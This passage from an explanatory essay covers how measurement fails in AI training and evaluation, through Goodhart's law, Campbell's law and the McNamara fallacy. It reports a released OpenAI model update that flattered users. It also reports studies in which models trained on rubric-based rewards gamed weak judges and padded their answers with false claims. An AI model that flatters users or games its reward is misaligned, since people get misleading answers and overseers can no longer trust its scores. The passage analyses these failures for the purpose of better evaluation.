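OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style, but several said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

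OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers' unease, which was not quantified. That is close to the McNamara fallacy, but OpenAI did not ignore its testers. It employed them because it believed that test scores would miss some problems, and it discussed their concerns before overruling them. The right decision is also easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

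OpenAI could have weighed the testers' concerns without a score for sycophancy. Suppose that releasing a harmful update is 20 times as bad as waiting two weeks, and that two weeks of investigation would find any problem. Waiting is then worthwhile if the testers' unease points to a serious problem more than one time in 20. OpenAI could have roughly estimated how often it does from its records of earlier releases.

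After the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, a better proxy that addresses the problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks, giving managers a figure for something they had previously judged by feel. But a sycophancy test would not have helped if the testers had noticed some other fault that nobody had a name for. For such faults, OpenAI separately promised to block a release on qualitative grounds even when the trial results look good.

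### Five reward models with the same mistake

OpenAI's reward and its trial both relied on users' approval, so both could be wrong in the same way. Shared errors also limit a popular defence against Goodhart's law in training, which is to combine several reward models into an *ensemble*. This can help if one model overrates a bad answer and the others don't, but not if they all overrate it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this works in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text they learned from. They then turned each into five reward models, varying a random element each time, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. But on two of the tasks, when two reward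 models built on different language models scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

Combining reward models helped because their mistakes differed. Ensembles of five gave better results than single reward models, and ensembles built on five different language models did best.

The ensembles did not correct mistakes that all their reward models shared. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became too short, and those rewarded for general quality became too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

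The formula for lucky high scores in the discussion of Goodhart's law shows why. Suppose each reward model's score is the answer's true quality, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error of its own. Averaging *n* models leaves

error variance = shared variance + (individual variance)/n.

If true quality and error both follow a bell curve and true quality has a variance of 1, an answer with an average score of 3 has an expected true quality of 3/(1 + error variance). The table assumes that a single reward model has an error variance of 1.

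| Reward models | Error variance | Expected quality at a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Five, with no shared error | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Five, with half the error variance shared | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| A million, with half the error variance shared | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When models share half their error, using a million of them instead of five barely reduces the error. Eisenstein and colleagues' models are small and old by today's standards, but this arithmetic applies to judges of any size.

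An omitted dimension is an extreme case of shared error. If nobody who rated the training examples considered whether an answer was too flattering, five reward models trained on those ratings may all fail to penalize flattery. Because the models share the same source of error, their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is good.

### Marking answers against a checklist

In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed *Rubrics as Rewards*, a method for training AI models on questions with no single right answer. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria written for a particular question. A second AI model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give three points for advising the person to call an ambulance and one for each possible cause mentioned. Developers can read a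 rubric and correct it, which is much harder with an ordinary reward model.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests separately for mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, trained a model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. They then had three leading models from different companies mark the answers again.

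With the weak judge, the trained model increasingly received credit it didn't deserve. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge removed most of this error.

The researchers then compared answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When the three leading models were given the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

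The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something and less than 9% for avoiding something. People can fairly easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each version only once. Their judges were also AI models, so real patients or doctors might value completeness more. Overall quality on the medical questions fell less than half as far with the better judge as with the weak one, but the better judge couldn't restore qualities that the rubrics hardly rewarded.

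*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score much as the formula above does, as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good. Reward hacking happens when training increases the bias part of the score. Averaging repeated scores from one judge would reduce the noise but leave the bias.

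Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the criteria before training.

These methods should help when developers know what a good answer is but have described it badly. Randomly leaving out criteria can't add a missing one. Revising the criteria in response to errors is more promising, since it can add a check for a fault nobody foresaw. But *MetaRubric* keeps the original rubric's intended requirements, so somebody still has to decide what those should be.

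### When a better measure is the right remedy

Many benchmarks do need better design. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Measuring What Matters*, for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the ability being measured, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a score of 71 against 70 reflects a better model or chance.

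These defects have known remedies. Researchers can define "reasoning" before they test it, choose tasks that represent it and report a margin of error. If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong because of their layout, its designers should fix the scoring. Advising them to rely on human judgement instead would be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to respond to the Minnesota misprint by explaining the limits of exams.

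People can also measure some omitted dimensions. Three of the four test-passing changes in METR's first study had formatting problems, which ordinary software can detect with almost no effort. Scale AI's researchers suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, and a rubric could easily take points off for length. False claims are harder to measure because the judge needs correct information to detect them.

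Measuring a missing quality works best when people can already name it and recognise it in examples. One test is to ask two experienced maintainers which of the same 100 code changes are too hard to maintain. If they mostly agree, they can use their answers to build a measure, then check it against their opinions of new changes, including some from models trained to score well on it. If they agree little more often than chance, a single number would hide their disagreement about what good code is.

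The result also depends on what maintainers are asked. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, but they rated about 85% of them as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. A score for how close a change is to acceptable may therefore be more reliable than a yes-or-no verdict.

People still need to use judgement when nobody has yet identified the problem, as when OpenAI's testers felt that something was off. They also need it when they disagree about the goal or have to decide how much of one quality to trade for another. OpenAI could use an accurate test for sycophancy to find that a new model flatters people 5% more often, but it would still have to judge whether better medical advice justifies the increase.

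Some measures are possible but take too many resources to use every time. OpenAI has another benchmark, GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. A software project could use automatic checks to reject code that fails its tests or breaks its formatting rules. Its maintainers would then have more time to decide whether they want to maintain the code that passes.

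## When another measure is the wrong remedy: pressure and search

Adding a measure can help when the existing ones leave out something that people can name and recognise. It helps much less when people cheat because too much depends on the result, or when researchers have picked a question because it was easy to study. For example, if a school district's staff are altering answers on the reading test, adding a science test won't stop the cheating.

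### Campbell and Ridgway on several indicators

Campbell hoped that several imperfect indicators would work better than one. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he wanted governments to try social programmes and keep, change or drop them according to how they did on "multiple imperfect criteria". In his 1976 paper, he called the advantage of using several indicators an assumption that many other commentators shared, and noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted it twenty years earlier.

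To see why Campbell might be right, suppose a district pays a teacher $100 for each point her class gains, either in reading alone or in its average across five subjects.

| What the teacher does | Paid on reading | Paid on the average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Drills the format of the reading test, which adds 10 points in reading | $1,000 | $200 |
| Teaches better, which adds 2 points in every subject | $200 | $200 |
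| Alters the answers, which adds 10 points in every subject | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With five subjects, drilling for one test earns the teacher a fifth of what it did, while better teaching earns the same. If she values the effort of drilling at $500, she will drill when only reading counts but not when all five subjects do. Altering the answers is still worthwhile, however, if she can get at five sets of papers as easily as one.

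Extra indicators reduce gaming when each one has to be gamed in a different way. Manheim warns that testing more subjects does nothing to stop pupils cheating. The extra tests also take up lesson time, and somebody has to work out how people could game each new measure.

Ridgway's 1956 article gave examples of measures that had misdirected people. In one, according to a summary by Martin, a retired professor, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of the month they picked quick cases and left more urgent ones waiting. Ridgway thought using several separate measures would create another problem, because each worker would have to judge whether a gain on one was worth a loss on another.

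A composite score avoids this by giving each measure a fixed weight. But Ridgway reported that a composite used by the Air Force had lowered morale, set crews against one another and distorted communication. Most of these effects are signs of strain rather than false numbers, so the case doesn't show that composites are easier to game.

Campbell and Ridgway also had different uses of measurement in mind. Campbell was writing about how to tell whether a programme works, and Ridgway about people whose performance is measured. A government can use ten indicators to evaluate a job-training scheme without basing anyone's pay on them.

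Other evidence gives Ridgway some support. Downes's *Goals Gone Wild*, a note on a paper of the same name, quotes the paper's warning that people with too many goals may focus more on those that are easy to achieve and measure, such as quantity, than on quality. A district that adds a vague target for curiosity to four precise ones may therefore do little for curiosity. *Measuring general managers' performances* compares market measures, accounting measures and combinations of measures, and finds that each falls short on at least one criterion, though some suit particular situations better.

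Too many targets can also stop people from improving anything. Suppose a school rejects any change that lowers one of its scores, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower each score. If the scores are independent, the school accepts one change in four when it has two scores, but only about one in a thousand when it has ten. In computer simulations, simple organisations with many goals that were only weakly related have similarly stopped improving.

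Campbell was probably right about judging programmes and Ridgway about judging people. But we can't determine from a handful of cases and some simulations how often extra targets reduce gaming and how often they spread it.

### Lowering the stakes

When pressure is the problem, the obvious remedy is to reduce it. Campbell recommended that researchers evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate the people who run them or depend on them. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that cowardice was also a reason, because people can sabotage a study that threatens their careers.

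Campbell also wanted politicians to justify a new programme by how serious the problem was, instead of promising that the programme would work. A poor result would then be a reason to try something else. Critics replied that a leader who sounds doubtful will get a half-hearted programme, and he agreed that this was a problem.

Another way to reduce pressure is to limit the reward. Manheim suggests paying sales staff a bonus for reaching a set figure, which gives them less reason to steal colleagues' credit or pester customers. But some will stop trying once they reach that figure. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before.

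The stakes attached to a measure can rise over time. British schools give children of about six a phonics check, which began as a way to find those at risk of reading difficulties. Manheim reports that it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* credits Ridgway with the further point that people are likely to read even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. A district that ends its bonuses but still reads out the scores at every staff meeting has therefore removed only some of the pressure.

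### Outside checks

In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching pupils the answers. The Seattle teachers' union monitored a later trial of the same kind of contract for abuses. Campbell wanted to make such monitoring permanent.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single interest can capture them all. An evaluator is a weaker safeguard if it depends on the companies it judges, as Arena does for some of its revenue.

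Outside checks can also catch honest mistakes. In 1990 the new Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures because its mirror was misshapen by just over two microns, about a fiftieth of the width of a hair. The contractor had judged the mirror correct using badly calibrated instruments, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

Checks and lower stakes work well together. Suppose altering test papers would earn a teacher $1,000 and getting caught would cost her $10,000. If she cares only about money, inspectors need to catch about one cheat in ten to deter her. If the district halves the bonus, one in twenty is enough. If the district instead adds four tests, each with its own $1,000 bonus, inspectors have five sets of papers to guard.

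### Tests that people can't prepare for

In 2015 American regulators learned that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Measuring more pollutants in the same test would not have stopped this, because the software would still have detected the test. A test at an unexpected time and in unexpected conditions would have been harder to cheat.

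Manheim describes three ways to make a measure less predictable:

- *Secrecy.* People can't game a measure that they don't know about. But they have to understand the goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. They also tend to work out the rule from who gets rewarded, and managers judged on the same results have a reason to leak it. Secrecy works best for a measure that people use once and then replace, such as an exam paper.
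- *Randomisation.* The district announces the possible measures but decides by lot which ones will count, or how much. People may think this unfair, and it weakens the link between good work and reward.
- *After-the-fact specification.* The district waits until the work is finished, then sets the weights or throws out any measure that people seem to have gamed. Feedback comes late, and whoever makes the choice can favour friends. Manheim would limit the choice to part of the measure and give it to somebody who isn't directly involved.

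Randomisation may deter less gaming than it seems to. Suppose the district draws one of the five subjects after the exams and pays $100 a point on that subject alone. A teacher who raises reading scores by ten points through drilling then has a one in five chance of earning $1,000 for it. That averages $200, the same as if the district paid on the average of all five subjects. The draw discourages teachers who dislike risk from drilling, but it also makes honest teachers' pay depend more on luck. Its main advantage here is that the district has to mark only one set of papers.

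All three methods can look unfair, which matters more to a public authority than to a private firm. A school could reasonably complain if it lost money under a secret formula.

### Noticing when a measure wears out

Most AI oversight relies on benchmarks and other tests, and the usual response when one stops working is to build a better one. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary, but think that evaluators should also find out why the old test failed. They recommend regular independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to track. They list four warning signs:

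- scores rise abruptly to near the maximum
- the best systems all score about the same
- benchmark scores improve but results in the real world don't
- test questions turn up in training data.

The first two signs could also mean that AI has improved. An evaluator can check by writing new questions of the same kind. If scores on the old benchmark rise from 60 to 90 while scores on the new questions rise only from 60 to 65, most of the gain was specific to the old questions. The list also misses some failures. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified made progress look slower than it was, so they would not show up as an abrupt rise.

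The third sign depends on records of what AI systems do after release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

They also want every major evaluation to have an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works. They argue that every measure decays under enough pressure. This is too strong, since a program that checks mathematical proofs can withstand a lot of pressure. But the proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a regulator could renew a measure that still works. A more serious problem is that replacing tests often makes it hard to tell whether AI systems have become safer over ten years. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while would help connect their results.

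Gasser and colleagues also oppose combining everything into one score. A company that uses AI to choose job applicants could report separately how well the system identifies good candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works equally well in different settings. Separate scores make trade-offs visible, but they don't reduce anyone's desire to look good on all three.

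### Science that uses AI

Extra measures are also a poor remedy for a bad choice of problem. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; since accepted by *Nature*) found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Yet papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers.

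The study covered 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, and identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. The model's classifications agreed well with expert labels on a sample. Many of the AI papers used older methods such as support vector machines. The results for papers since 2023 are consistent but preliminary.

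To measure how much ground the papers covered, the researchers had another model turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and calculated the centre of each group, **c**. The "knowledge extent" of a group is the distance from its centre to the farthest paper,

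KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖,

where **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field and compared the medians.

The 4.63% is therefore a difference in distance and does not mean that about one topic in twenty has disappeared. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. Since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, science as a whole may hardly have narrowed.

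AI papers might also lie close together partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network", even when they study different things. Comparing them with papers that share some other method would help test this. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think many researchers are crowding around popular problems without taking much notice of one another.

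The threefold gap in output mostly reflects who takes up AI. Hao and colleagues compared scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records. The AI users published only 9.61% more by year ten, and their citations were 24.45% higher. The researchers say they can't fully establish that AI caused the gains. Even so, a scientist who saw these figures would have a reason to use AI, whatever happened to the range of topics.

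To find out why AI papers cluster, Hao and colleagues counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset". Topics with more of these words also had a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and funding priority were almost unrelated to its share of AI papers. The researchers describe the result as science working "under the lamp post".

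But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics, and AI papers were narrower than other papers even on topics with similar amounts of data.

### Lamp post or McNamara fallacy?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Hao and colleagues' results as evidence of the McNamara fallacy. It points out that AI methods need a number to optimise and often a lot of data, which pushes researchers who use AI towards problems that offer both.

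Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would carry charge inside a new kind of battery. AI systems can propose materials to suit any property someone specifies, but a person first has to decide whether the greatest obstacle is how well the material conducts, how stable it is where it meets other parts of the battery, or how easily a factory can make it.

Suppose three chemists all use AI to look for electrolytes that conduct better:

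- Anna believes that manufacturing is the real obstacle, but she has a large dataset on conductivity and none on manufacturing.
- Ben no longer thinks of manufacturing as part of what makes a good electrolyte, because no score in his field reflects it.
- Carla would like to study manufacturing, but she needs three papers by next year to keep her job.

Anna's mistake is the streetlight effect and Ben's is the McNamara fallacy, while Carla is responding to pressure. If data on manufacturing became as easy to get as data on conductivity, Anna would switch. Ben might not look at them, and Carla would switch only if she could publish just as quickly.

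Hao and colleagues' data record what scientists published, not what they thought important, so the data can't show how many scientists resemble each chemist. The link with data-rich topics fits Anna best. Bisht and colleagues' label fits better when someone is judging importance, such as a funding panel that treats conductivity as the whole value of a battery material. Bisht and colleagues are also right that AI systems still depend on people to make this judgement.

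### Paying for new data and hard questions

Anna needs new data. Hao and colleagues recommend building AI that helps scientists make new observations and run new experiments, as well as analyse existing data. Bisht and colleagues want journals and funders to preserve failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making certain new compounds.

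She may also need money for the attempt itself, because others will share what she learns. In the game with five projects, a payment of just over 0.5 would have persuaded one person to try a hidden project. If the others had stayed with the medium project at first, the group would have gained 3.5 on average. Real funders don't know the odds so precisely, but they can set aside money for questions that lack data and pay for a serious attempt even if it fails.

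If a funder instead rewarded novelty using knowledge extent, a university could raise its score by publishing one very strange paper and leaving the other 999 as they were, because the measure depends only on the farthest paper. Bisht and colleagues suggest recording every hypothesis that AI systems generate and using the record to train future systems to repeat one another less. This could help, but only if the hypotheses must also be plausible, since systems could otherwise avoid repetition by generating nonsense.

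Consulting more AI systems would probably widen the search only a little. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of 50 papers on materials and asked for new hypotheses. By their measure, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten different models contained 3.6. With 52 biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Ideas about the same paper will inevitably overlap, so a comparison with ten human scientists would be useful.

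New data would not be enough for Ben, because he and his colleagues need to discuss what makes a good battery material and how much manufacturing should count. Bisht and colleagues propose publishing expert reviews of research proposals so that AI systems can learn how scientists judge importance. Published reviews would also let other scientists challenge those judgements. Carla needs a longer contract, or an employer who doesn't count papers.

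### When remedies conflict

A remedy for one fault can make another worse. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them, but also harder for outside critics to notice what the test leaves out. Outsiders could find the unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public. A developer can reduce this conflict by publishing retired questions and letting a few independent reviewers see the current ones in confidence.

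Outside evaluators can cause a similar problem. An inspector who spends one day at a school is less likely to alter its results than the head teacher, but she also knows less about the pupils. She may therefore rely on whatever she can count, which is a step towards the McNamara fallacy.

Lower stakes can leave errors undiscovered. If nothing had depended on the Minnesota exam, the father who exposed the faulty answer key might never have asked to see his daughter's paper.

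| Fault | Remedy that fits | Tempting wrong remedy | What the wrong remedy does | What the right remedy can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara fallacy | Decide what the missing part is worth, and protect time or money for it | A more accurate version of the existing measure | People trust the measure more and still neglect the missing part | Relying on judgement gives people with an interest more room to exaggerate |
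| Goodhart's law | Optimise less hard, and check results against evidence that isn't a target | More targets with the same errors | The scores rise together and seem to confirm one another | Stopping early can give up real gains |
| Campbell's law | Lower the stakes, use outside checks and make tests less predictable | More indicators under the same people's control | People have more figures to corrupt | Secret tests hide omissions from outside critics |
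| Streetlight effect | Pay for new data and for serious attempts at hard questions | A score for novelty | Researchers produce unusual work that may not address the hard question | A large new dataset can attract everyone to the same place |
| Measurement error | Correct the measure and score the results again | Lower stakes | The error remains, and fewer people have a reason to look for it | Publishing the questions so that people can check them also lets people memorise them |
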